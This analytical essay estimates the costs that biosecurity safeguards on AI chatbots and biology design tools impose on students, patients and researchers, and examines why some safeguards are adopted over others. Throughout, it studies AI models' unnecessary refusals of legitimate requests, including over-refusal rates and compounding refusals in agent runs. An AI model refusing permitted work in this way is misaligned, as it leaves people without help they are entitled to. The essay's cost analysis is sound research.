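The numbers below are illustrative. They compare a million students who meet refusals with 10,000 researchers who apply for access.

| | Low estimate for students | High estimate for students |
|---|---|---|
| Requests (1,000,000 students × 20) | 20 million | 20 million |
| Blocked (10%) | 2 million | 2 million |
| Share of blocked requests not recovered | 10% | 90% |
| Value of each | $1 | $10 |
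| Yearly cost to students | $200,000 | $18 million |
| Yearly cost to researchers (10,000 × 20 hours × $75) | $15 million | $15 million |

Researchers lose 75 times as much as students under the low estimate, but students lose more under the high one, although the refusal rate is the same. The benchmarks measure only the share of requests blocked, so even a perfect benchmark could not show which group loses more.

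The $15 million figure for researchers is also uncertain. It would fall to $5 million a year if each approval lasted three years, but it would rise if the example counted delay and exclusion, which it sets at zero. The 20 hours of paperwork are 1% of a 2,000-hour working year. A researcher who loses more than 1% of a year's output for lack of access is therefore worse off than one who did the paperwork and got in.

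Recovered requests also have a cost. In the low estimate, students recover 1.8 million requests. If each takes an extra minute, that is 30,000 hours, which at $10 an hour comes to $300,000, more than the cost of the lost answers. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of inconvenience in its scoring. It gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 2 for an unnecessary refusal, because the user must then seek help elsewhere. Lei, Yang and colleagues chose the 2-point penalty rather than deriving it from measurements.

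The penalty for refusing affects how cautious a model should be. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and an unnecessary refusal loses *C*, the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (*L* − *C*) ÷ (1 + *L*). For a question where a mistake loses 8 points, the threshold is 89% if refusals carry no penalty and 67% if they lose 2 points. The benchmark covers mistaken answers, not weapons, but in both cases a developer who assigns no penalty to refusals will end up with a model that refuses too often.

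### What a lost answer is worth

The best published values for ordinary users come from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?* In March 2026 they asked each of about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The team used the share who accepted each amount to estimate an average value of $124.50 a month and a median of about $11.40. The average is much higher because some people value chatbots very highly, and 12% turned down even $500.

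*What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article, reports 2.5 billion messages a day from over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, or about 108 messages per user per month. Dividing the average and median values by 108 gives roughly $1.15 and 11 cents per message, respectively.

This calculation combines the value Americans place on chatbots with worldwide usage from an earlier year. The survey question was also about losing every chatbot, whereas a refusal removes one answer from one chatbot. The survey's offers and answers were hypothetical. Only about 3% of US households actually paid for AI in February, according to bank data cited by New England Public Media (2026). That doesn't prove that people place little value on it, since the free versions are good enough for many. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative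 AI worth?* reports that by July the value per user had fallen slightly, but growth in the number of users had raised the national total to $183 billion a year.

Estimates for professional work are higher. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how long a professional would need to do the tasks in 100,000 conversations. The median conversation covered work that would cost $54, and Claude saved about 80% of the time, which is worth about $43. The estimate excludes time spent checking and finishing the work. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have mostly found savings of 14% to 56%, though some found none. Savings in that range would make the median conversation worth $8 to $30. A conversation usually contains several requests, but a user who is refused at the start can lose help with all of them.

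So $1 is a reasonable value for a casual question and $10 for a piece of professional work. If each blocked question is worth $1.15, the students in the example would lose at most $2.3 million, even if they never got an answer to any of them. For their loss to exceed the researchers' $15 million, each question would have to be worth more than $7.50, several times the value of the average message. A patient's question about a cancer prognosis could be worth that much, but it seems unlikely that most exam revision questions are.

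Wages are an imperfect guide to such values. *LifeVal* (2026), which tests AI on everyday consumer tasks, found that household spending, wages in related occupations and other measures explained only about 40% of the variation in what people said they would pay for help. For instance, people may highly value help with managing their finances but spend little on it directly.

### Small losses to many people, large losses to a few

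Far more people ask chatbots about health than the million students in the example. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day do so on ChatGPT, and that more than 5% of messages are about health care. Five per cent of 2.5 billion daily messages is 125 million. If a safeguard blocked one in 1,000 of these, and people never got the help they wanted for a tenth of the blocked messages, the loss at $1 each would be about $4.6 million a year.

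OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, from about 1.3 million users. Suppose 5% of the messages and 5% of the users are in subjects that weapons safeguards cover. Wintermute and colleagues found a 40% block rate for OpenAI's filter on routine research tasks. If a filter blocked these messages at the same rate, and scientists failed to recover a tenth of the blocked ones at a cost of $10 each, they would lose about $8.7 million a year.

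The totals are similar, but the loss is about 11 cents for each of 40 million patients and $134 for each of 65,000 scientists. Although both calculations contain guesses, the difference per person is so large that it would probably remain even if the guesses changed considerably.

### How many blocked requests people recover

Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 shows how well software developers coped without it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that some kinds of output fell sharply for two working days, then recovered as Italians turned to tools to bypass the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though less experienced programmers became more productive.

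Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Beyond Code*, which followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban. Compared with developers in the other two countries, Italians produced 6.4% less during the ban, and their use of new programming languages, a sign of learning, fell by 8.4%. The longer period makes this the better test of lasting losses, since many software projects take more than a few days.

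When output falls by 6.4%, the share of ChatGPT's contribution that people failed to recover depends on how large that contribution was. If ChatGPT had contributed 10% of their output, they failed to recover about two-thirds of its contribution. If it had contributed half, they failed to recover about an eighth. The 6.4% therefore isn't the share of requests they failed to recover. Substitutes are also easier to find now, since the users Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed had an average of 2.6 AI products each. A student refused by one chatbot can usually ask another, but a virologist may find that every leading model has a similar filter.

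However, some people give up when they can't use a chatbot. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work without chatbots for four days and keep diaries. Some postponed tasks, abandoned them or settled for worse results. Several avoided asking colleagues because they feared being a burden, though two found human help better than a chatbot's. Participants also said they understood their work better when they did it themselves, so a refusal may occasionally benefit a student. Ten people are too few to estimate how often people find another way to do the work.

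### Why research in many steps is more exposed

An AI agent working on a research project may have to search papers, write code, analyse data and design a molecule, and a refusal at any step can stop the run. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of runs will be refused at least once (1 − 0.95^10), compared with 5% for a student who asks a single question. A refusal at the ninth step may also waste the work of the first eight.

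Refusals are often not independent of one another, because filters respond to subject matter. A project on a dangerous virus may trigger one at every step, while a project on a human enzyme triggers none. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found a similar pattern outside biology. Averaged across models, the rate of mistaken refusals ranged from 1.4% on a test of logical inference to 14.7% on judging offensive language. On the offensive-language task, individual models refused between 0% and 87% of the time.

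The same 5% average can therefore produce very different results:

| Pattern of refusals | Ten-step runs that fail |
|---|---|
| Every step of every project has a 5% chance | 40% |
| One project in ten has a 50% chance at each step, the rest none | 10% |
| One project in 20 meets a refusal at every step, the rest none | 5% |

Clustering reduces the number of failed projects but concentrates them in a few laboratories, which may be unable to use the model at all.

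A user who is watching can often keep a refusal from ending a run. If the user gets past four refusals in five, the chance of a run-ending refusal falls to 1% per step, and about 10% of ten-step runs fail if the steps are independent. The Decoder reports a comparable effect for ordinary failures. On Anthropic's API, Claude's success rate fell below 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In the chat app, where users can correct Claude's course, Anthropic estimated that this would happen only at about 19 hours. Automating more of a research project could therefore make the same refusal rate more disruptive.

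### The price of delayed research

An hour of a scientist's time may be worth more to society than the scientist's wage. The economists Jones and Summers estimate that each dollar invested in innovation produces $4 to $20 in social benefits, according to the technology think tank ITIF (2020). Their method treats research and development as the main source of productivity growth. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, explains that US spending of 2.7% of GDP on research and development gives a yearly return of 67%, which corresponds to growth of about 1.8% a year (1.8 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 0.67).

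Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) found little consensus on how large the benefits are. These figures are also averages for all research, so a particular virology project may be worth much more or nothing.

Delaying research costs much less than losing it. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on work with social benefits of $4 million to $20 million. If the laboratory does a year's work one month late, and society values benefits 5% less for each year it waits, the delay costs about $17,000 to $83,000. If the staff lose a month's work, the cost is 20 times as much, about $330,000 to $1.7 million. Most waits for AI access are probably closer to the first case, because scientists can do other things in the meantime. Vaccine research during an outbreak is an exception, because a month's delay can lead to many deaths.

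Multiplying the researchers' $15 million paperwork cost by 4 to 20 would raise it to $60 million to $300 million. But the values for students and patients include only what they gain themselves, not what society gains from better-educated scientists or healthier people. Applying the multiplier only to the researchers would exaggerate how much more they lose than students and patients do.

### Costs that the formulas leave out

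Multiplying requests by an average value leaves out the indirect and downstream losses that Berger and colleagues identified under the select agent rules. If a scientist drops a project because of one refusal, the estimate includes only the value of the lost request, perhaps $10.

The same problem applies to people who never enter a field. Suppose refusals deterred one in 10,000 of the million students, or 100 people, from biology. At $75 an hour, their work would be worth $15 million a year, the same as the cost of all the researchers' paperwork. The real loss would be smaller because they would do other useful work, but even a tiny effect on careers could outweigh every other term. No survey of students or scientists has measured this effect.

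A total also doesn't show who bears the cost. In *HealMed*, OpenAI's older GPT-4o refused none of the questions in English, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. With 400 questions per language, those two languages accounted for 14 of about 16 refusals. These numbers are small, and a weapons safeguard may not have caused the refusals. Still, people with access to fewer doctors may lose more from each refusal. Measuring value by what people would pay can hide this, because a poor patient can't pay as much as a rich one for the same answer.

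The largest omission is the harm that safeguards prevent. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. Safeguards that cost students and researchers $33 million a year, the total from the high estimate, would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of that pandemic by about one in 300,000. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so even an exact cost figure could not show whether the safeguards were worthwhile. An exact figure could help a developer choose between two safeguards that gave the same protection.

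*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) shows how much the case for science depends on the estimate of harm. Clancy modelled a one-year pause in all science, weighing the lost income and health against the benefit of delaying engineered pandemics. Leaving aside the end of civilisation, science remains worthwhile unless these pandemics raise the yearly death rate by more than about 0.15 percentage points. Clancy derived much lower forecasts from a 170-person tournament: 0.0021 points for superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 0.0385 for specialists.

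Including the risk of human extinction can reverse the answer. With the specialists' forecasts, slower science comes out ahead in one version of the model if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' much lower forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more. A weapons safeguard should compare better than a general pause because it slows a small part of science and targets the danger directly. How much better depends on how many attacks it would stop.

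## Do these costs influence which safeguards are adopted?

Developers and governments should consider a safeguard's costs when deciding whether to adopt it. If two safeguards prevent the same amount of harm, the one that burdens legitimate users less is better. But decisions become biased when developers and governments respond mainly to the costs that are easiest to count, or to the people best able to complain, and neglect other costs that are just as large.

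### Safeguards on chatbots and on design tools

Nearly every leading chatbot has safeguards against biological misuse, and very few design tools do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiled a database of 1,196 AI models for biology released since September 2024, including the language models behind the main chatbots. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports documented safeguards for 95% of the leading language models and 1.4% of the others. These percentages imply about 21 of the 22 leading language models and 17 of the other 1,174 models.

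Language models and biology models also use different kinds of safeguards. About 20 of the 21 language models filter requests or answers during use, and about 13 restrict who gets access. Only about one of the 17 biology models filters during use. About 11 of the biology models rely on extra training to make the model safer, and six rely on leaving out hazardous data, as Evo 2 and the downloadable version of ESM3 do.

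Epoch AI used language models to extract these details from scientific papers, and its staff then checked every reported safeguard. The 17 are therefore probably real, but the count may leave out safeguards that the language models missed or that developers never wrote about.

The 1.4% may also overstate the gap, because many of these models pose little risk. A tool that predicts whether a protein will dissolve in water, for example, doesn't need a weapons safeguard. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy research organisations, account for this in their Global Risk Index by rating the tools' potential for misuse. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the team found 1,131 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as red, meaning high concern, and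 15 as amber, meaning they needed a closer look case by case. More than 60% of the red tools are open source.

The 23% share of red tools applies only to this advanced group and is weak evidence about the other 1,074. But if developers matched safeguards to risk, the red tools should have more safeguards than the rest of the group. *The race we're losing* (2026), a personal blog, reports that the assessment found no correlation between a tool's risk and its safeguards. This claim is second-hand, and 57 tools may be too few to reveal a correlation. If only four of them had safeguards, for example, chance alone would leave all 13 red tools without safeguards about a third of the time.

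By these counts, scientists seem to have been spared most expert-targeted safeguards on design tools. Whatever spared them doesn't extend to chatbots, which still refuse requests from many of the same scientists.

### Four possible biases

| Possible bias | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Developers correct the costs they can easily count | Blocked harmless questions fall before waiting times or abandoned projects do |
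| Organised groups resist better than scattered ones | Safeguards are lighter where users have associations, journals or lobbyists |
| Companies protect paying customers | Large customers get exemptions before students and free users |
| Nobody sees the costs to people who never apply | Developers improve the form for applicants but leave the entry rules alone |

The economist Mancur Olson set out the reasoning behind the prediction about organised groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a protest succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. In a large group where each person has little at stake, nearly everyone does, and the protest never happens. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake are more likely to act.

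The earlier rough estimates put the yearly cost of blocked requests at 11 cents for each of 40 million patients and $134 for each of 65,000 scientists. An hour spent protesting costs a patient more than 11 cents, so it isn't worthwhile even if success is certain. A scientist whose hour is worth $75 gains only if that hour raises the chance of success by more than 56 percentage points (75 ÷ 134), which is also unrealistic. But a drug company with 500 such scientists has $67,000 a year at stake, so an hour of one employee's time is worthwhile if it raises the chance by just over 0.1 percentage points. If Olson's argument holds, companies and existing associations will do most of the resisting, and individual scientists will do little more than patients unless somebody has already organised them.

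The biases can also favor different groups. A developer that corrects the problems it can count might help the public first, because its logs contain many blocked questions from the public. One that protects its best customers might start with drug companies. Cases where the biases predict different choices are the most informative about which bias is influencing a developer.

### The AlphaFold 3 dispute

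Scientists won their clearest victory over restricted access to a design tool in 2024. Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules, including drugs. DeepMind had shared the code of AlphaFold 2, but it offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, the site allowed 10 predictions a day, later 20, and only a fixed list of small molecules that left out new drug candidates.

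Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist, told GEN that researchers were emailing each other within an hour of the AlphaFold3 paper's publication. Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, then wrote to *Nature*'s editors. In their letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, they objected that nobody could test the paper's main claims, and that turning its outline of the algorithm into working code would take months. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. More than 1,000 people eventually signed.

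That November, DeepMind kept its promise. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to request them, according to *Nature* reporting excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

The speed of the reversal fits Olson's argument. Structural biologists are a fairly small community, they already knew one another, and many needed the software for their work. They could also apply pressure, because authors were supposed to share their code under *Nature*'s own policy.

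The dispute is weaker evidence about weapons safeguards, because the restriction seems to have been mainly commercial. Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, quotes DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on the need to avoid "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The journal raised the subject of weapons when its editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, listed biosecurity among the factors it considers in deciding whether authors must share code (Retraction Watch, *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024).

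Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) had already published DeepMind's own assessment, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*. After consulting more than 50 experts, they concluded that the model could be "safely released" and added no material risk compared with similar tools. They were assessing release through a website, so this doesn't prove that DeepMind then thought the weights were equally safe to share, though it did share them six months later. The one weapons safeguard they described was a trial that blocked a small number of viral protein sequences on the website. They kept it narrow to avoid hindering beneficial work, before anyone had complained.

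Johnson, a doctoral student who designs proteins by computer, did not object to every restriction. DeepMind had published the code for AlphaMissense, a model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases, but withheld parts of the model, citing safety. Johnson considered this a fair compromise because other groups could rebuild the model with enough effort, but an attacker couldn't simply download it. This is only one critic's opinion, but it suggests that scientists might accept a safeguard more readily when the developer gives a security reason and restricts only what that reason requires.

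Academics who want the *AlphaFold 3* weights fill in a form, and Google decides at its "sole discretion", according to Google DeepMind's request page. DeepMind aims to reply within two to three business days, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a target for its biology programmes. Scientists at drug companies, which compete with Isomorphic, still couldn't use the model commercially. DeepMind gave way to academics, who had signed the letter in large numbers, but kept the restriction that protected its business.

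The victory didn't extend to the next model. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that nearly two years after AlphaFold 3, Isomorphic announced a more powerful system and kept it entirely to itself. Wankowicz and colleagues had accepted in 2024 that so little disclosure would be appropriate for an announcement on a company's website. Their complaint depended on publication in a journal, so a company that doesn't need to publish in one can avoid that pressure.

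### Who got relief first on Fable 5

When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it helped the public but left professional research blocked. Drug companies are better organised than patients and pay more for AI, so this choice counts against both Olson's prediction that better-organised groups win and the idea that companies put their best customers first.

Anthropic doesn't count blocked dual-use research as a false positive, so a team that set out to reduce false positives would naturally work on questions from pupils and patients. This fits the prediction that developers first correct the costs they can count.

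However, sound judgement would lead to the same order, because unblocking questions about blood tests gives an attacker almost no help, while unblocking virology might help a great deal. Anthropic stated this reason openly, and nothing about the revision shows that the company would have acted differently if it had counted researchers' losses just as carefully.

Paying customers may have had more influence on the exemptions. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists at first admitted only invited organisations, and students have no equivalent. But a programme that has to check identities suits organisations whether or not they pay well. Without figures on Anthropic's revenue from biology, nobody outside the company can separate the commercial motive from the practical one.

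### Research burden in US government decisions

Scientists have more often had formal chances to argue about the burden of safeguards with governments than with companies. In 2025 and 2026 the US government dealt with three kinds of control that affect skilled researchers: rules for biological AI models, screening of DNA orders, and limits on risky pathogen research. Scientists' arguments about burden fared differently in each case.

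In late 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for advice on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. Rosetta Commons (2025), a consortium of protein-design laboratories, argued in its response that sharing code and weights had opened these tools to researchers without computing expertise. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had told developers to report large models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

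The scientists' opposition to strict controls probably had little to do with the removal of one. Trump had promised to revoke the whole order, most of which concerned other uses of AI. His administration also wants more AI in science. It launched the Genesis Mission for that purpose in November 2025, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). As that title indicates, the administration also called for monitoring dangers from AI in its later policy on high-risk biology.

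Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences and verify customers. This safeguard is partly aimed at experts, since ordering and assembling a virus's genes takes skill, and it applies whichever AI model produced the design. It doesn't catch every dangerous design. Zakaria notes that Microsoft researchers found AI-generated sequences could get past DNA companies' screening tools, which prompted work on better detection. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the US rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal research funding under Biden. A notice on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* confirms that Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace the 2024 framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

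The new version is stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who violates the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

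Organised groups mostly asked for synthesis screening. EBRC (2025), the engineering-biology consortium, told the government that it "strongly supports" comprehensive and verifiable screening. Two months earlier it had published Rivera's paper arguing against managed access as the main control for current design tools. Rivera's views need not be those of the consortium's members, but judging by the two documents, EBRC does not seem to reflexively oppose every measure that takes up researchers' time. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers in a public call for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

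Olson's argument can explain support for a rule as well as resistance to one. DNA companies that already screen compete with others that save money by not screening, and a rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. The companies that screen are few, and each has a lot at stake. AI companies may also gain, because less depends on their own safeguards when DNA orders are checked, although a sincere fear of pandemics would lead them to sign the same letter. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry support among the sources of the policy's momentum. It lists regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, among the policy's risks.

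Much of the remaining work falls on people with less say. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomed the policy, expects it to add an enormous amount of work for universities' biosafety officers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. No published figure estimates the hours involved.

Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder and one of the main supporters of screening, has set numerical targets for security but not for the burden on customers. By 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants buying DNA to remain "low-cost and low-friction" for legitimate customers, but gives no number for this goal. In 2030 it will therefore be much harder to tell whether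 buying DNA has become too expensive or difficult than whether suppliers have met the security targets.

Neither NTI's summary nor the account in *Science* identifies a provision that officials softened to spare researchers. The gradual introduction of the rules and the permission for limited offline use of laboratory DNA printers may be such concessions. The policy also leaves out privately funded laboratories, probably because the White House can attach conditions to federal grants by itself but needs Congress to bind everyone else.

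Scientists complained most about the policy on dangerous pathogens, but those complaints apparently had the least effect. In 2025 the government paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. The policy that followed in July 2026 bars federal funding for seven categories of experiment, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade immunity, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026, in Chinese). It seems to cover all pathogens, whereas earlier rules used narrower lists. Before applying for a grant, researchers must look for and assess any serious harms their projects could cause.

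Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of such research, thought the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also notes that some supporters of regulation feared the vague wording would make the rules harder to follow. The 40 projects stayed paused, although tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

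Nextgov quotes three principles that Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, gave for the policy: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must assess risks, and researchers and funders will answer for their decisions. None concerns the burden on legitimate work. Infectious-disease researchers have universities, journals and professional societies to speak for them, so their lack of success suggests that organisation is not enough to defeat a burdensome safeguard. The widespread suspicion that laboratory research caused the COVID-19 pandemic probably affected the outcome more than any estimate of the burden on research.

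### Explanations other than bias

Chatbots are easier to control than biological design tools. A few companies make the leading language models and run them on their own computers, so they can add a filter quickly. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that many research groups in many countries make biological tools, which makes self-regulation less likely to work. Zakaria counted tools from 76 countries and also noted that nobody can recall a tool after an open release.

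This probably explains much of the gap in adoption, but not all of it, judging by Epoch AI's figures. About 45 of the 1,196 models are available only through an API. Even if all 22 leading language models were among them, at least 23 others would be biology models that run on a developer's computers, where the developer could add a filter. Only about one biology model in the database has such a filter. Some of the 23 may pose no risk worth filtering for, but clearly not every developer who can control a tool filters it.

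Money and attention may account for part of the remainder. Universities make most of the tools, and Rivera thinks few academic groups could afford to run access controls. Companies are much more prominent among the developers of the 72 models that Epoch AI marks as notable, for example because many scientists cite them. If all 22 language models are in this group, about four of the other 50 notable models have safeguards (8%), compared with about 13 of the 1,124 models not marked as notable (1.2%). The numbers are small, but they are consistent with developers taking more precautions when they have more staff or more reputation to lose.

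Some developers may fail to adopt safeguards because they don't know what to do, not because of the costs. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects 10 to 20 examples of how makers of biological AI discuss misuse, for others to use as models. It is intended for developers who know their tools could be misused but are unsure how to address this.

Alternatively, decision-makers may have judged novices to be the more urgent danger. Far more people know a little biology than can design a new pathogen, and a chatbot that explains things in plain language removes an obstacle that used to stop most novices. Design tools require expertise. On this reasoning, it was sensible to start with chatbots whatever the costs to either group. The argument weakens as chatbots and design tools merge. Both Zakaria and Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for NTI, warn that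 language models able to run design tools could make those tools usable by non-experts.

Specialists also dispute how dangerous design tools are. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, found that current biological models have limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that little published work measures what these models would let an attacker do. A catalogue can show that a model exists and whether anyone can download it, but not what people could do with it. The 13 red ratings in the Global Risk Index are reasons for further tests, which Zakaria recommends. If the danger turns out to be small, developers were right to leave most tools without safeguards, even if their reasons were poor.

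Advocates of safeguards also consider research costs. Yassif wants to manage access to new datasets on pathogens but opposes removing existing ones from the internet, because removal would probably be futile and could harm research and public health systems that use them. This is the proper way for a cost to influence a safeguard, because Yassif weighs the harm to legitimate users against what the restriction would achieve. Records of which safeguards were adopted don't show whether a proposal was narrowed for this reason or because a powerful group objected.

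### How to tell bias from sound judgement

The timing of a change is one clue to whether a developer relaxed a safeguard on its own judgement or under pressure. Judgement seems more likely if the change followed new evidence about risk or a better filter that made it safe to relax the safeguard, and pressure if only the number of complaints had changed. DeepMind reversed its position on AlphaFold 3 after a letter, without changing its published view of the risk. Anthropic revised Fable 5 after both complaints and several weeks of work on the classifier, so the timing fits either explanation.

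A comparison within design tools would be more informative, because it would hold the type of user roughly constant. If judgement explains which safeguards are adopted, then among tools from developers with similar budgets, red tools should have more safeguards than amber ones, and amber ones more than the rest. If Olson's argument is right, tools with well-organised users should have fewer safeguards than other tools at the same level of risk. Researchers could check by combining the Global Risk Index's ratings with Epoch AI's safeguard details, which are not in its public database but are available to researchers on request. There are only about 17 safeguards on biology models, though, so even a strong pattern might not show up yet.

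Costs that nobody has recorded can't be compared, so they need a different test. OpenAI or Anthropic could start publishing the missing figures on waiting times and abandoned applications. If the company then simplified its entry rules while the risk stayed the same, the costs had probably been too high all along and gone unnoticed because nobody counted them. If it kept the rules as they were, it may already have known about the costs and accepted them, or it may not respond to this kind of cost even when it has the figures.

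Epoch AI and RAND set out to count tools and rate risks, not to explain why developers adopt safeguards. Hopkins comes closer by analyzing the politics behind DNA screening, but it covers only one safeguard. None of them directly tests for bias, but a fairly inexpensive experiment could. Researchers would give officials and safety staff descriptions of two safeguards that offer the same protection and take the same total number of hours from legitimate users. One description would give a measured rate of blocked requests, and the other would describe scientists who never applied. For half the participants, these details would be swapped between the safeguards. If participants consistently preferred whichever safeguard had the unmeasured cost, the way people count costs would be influencing their choice.
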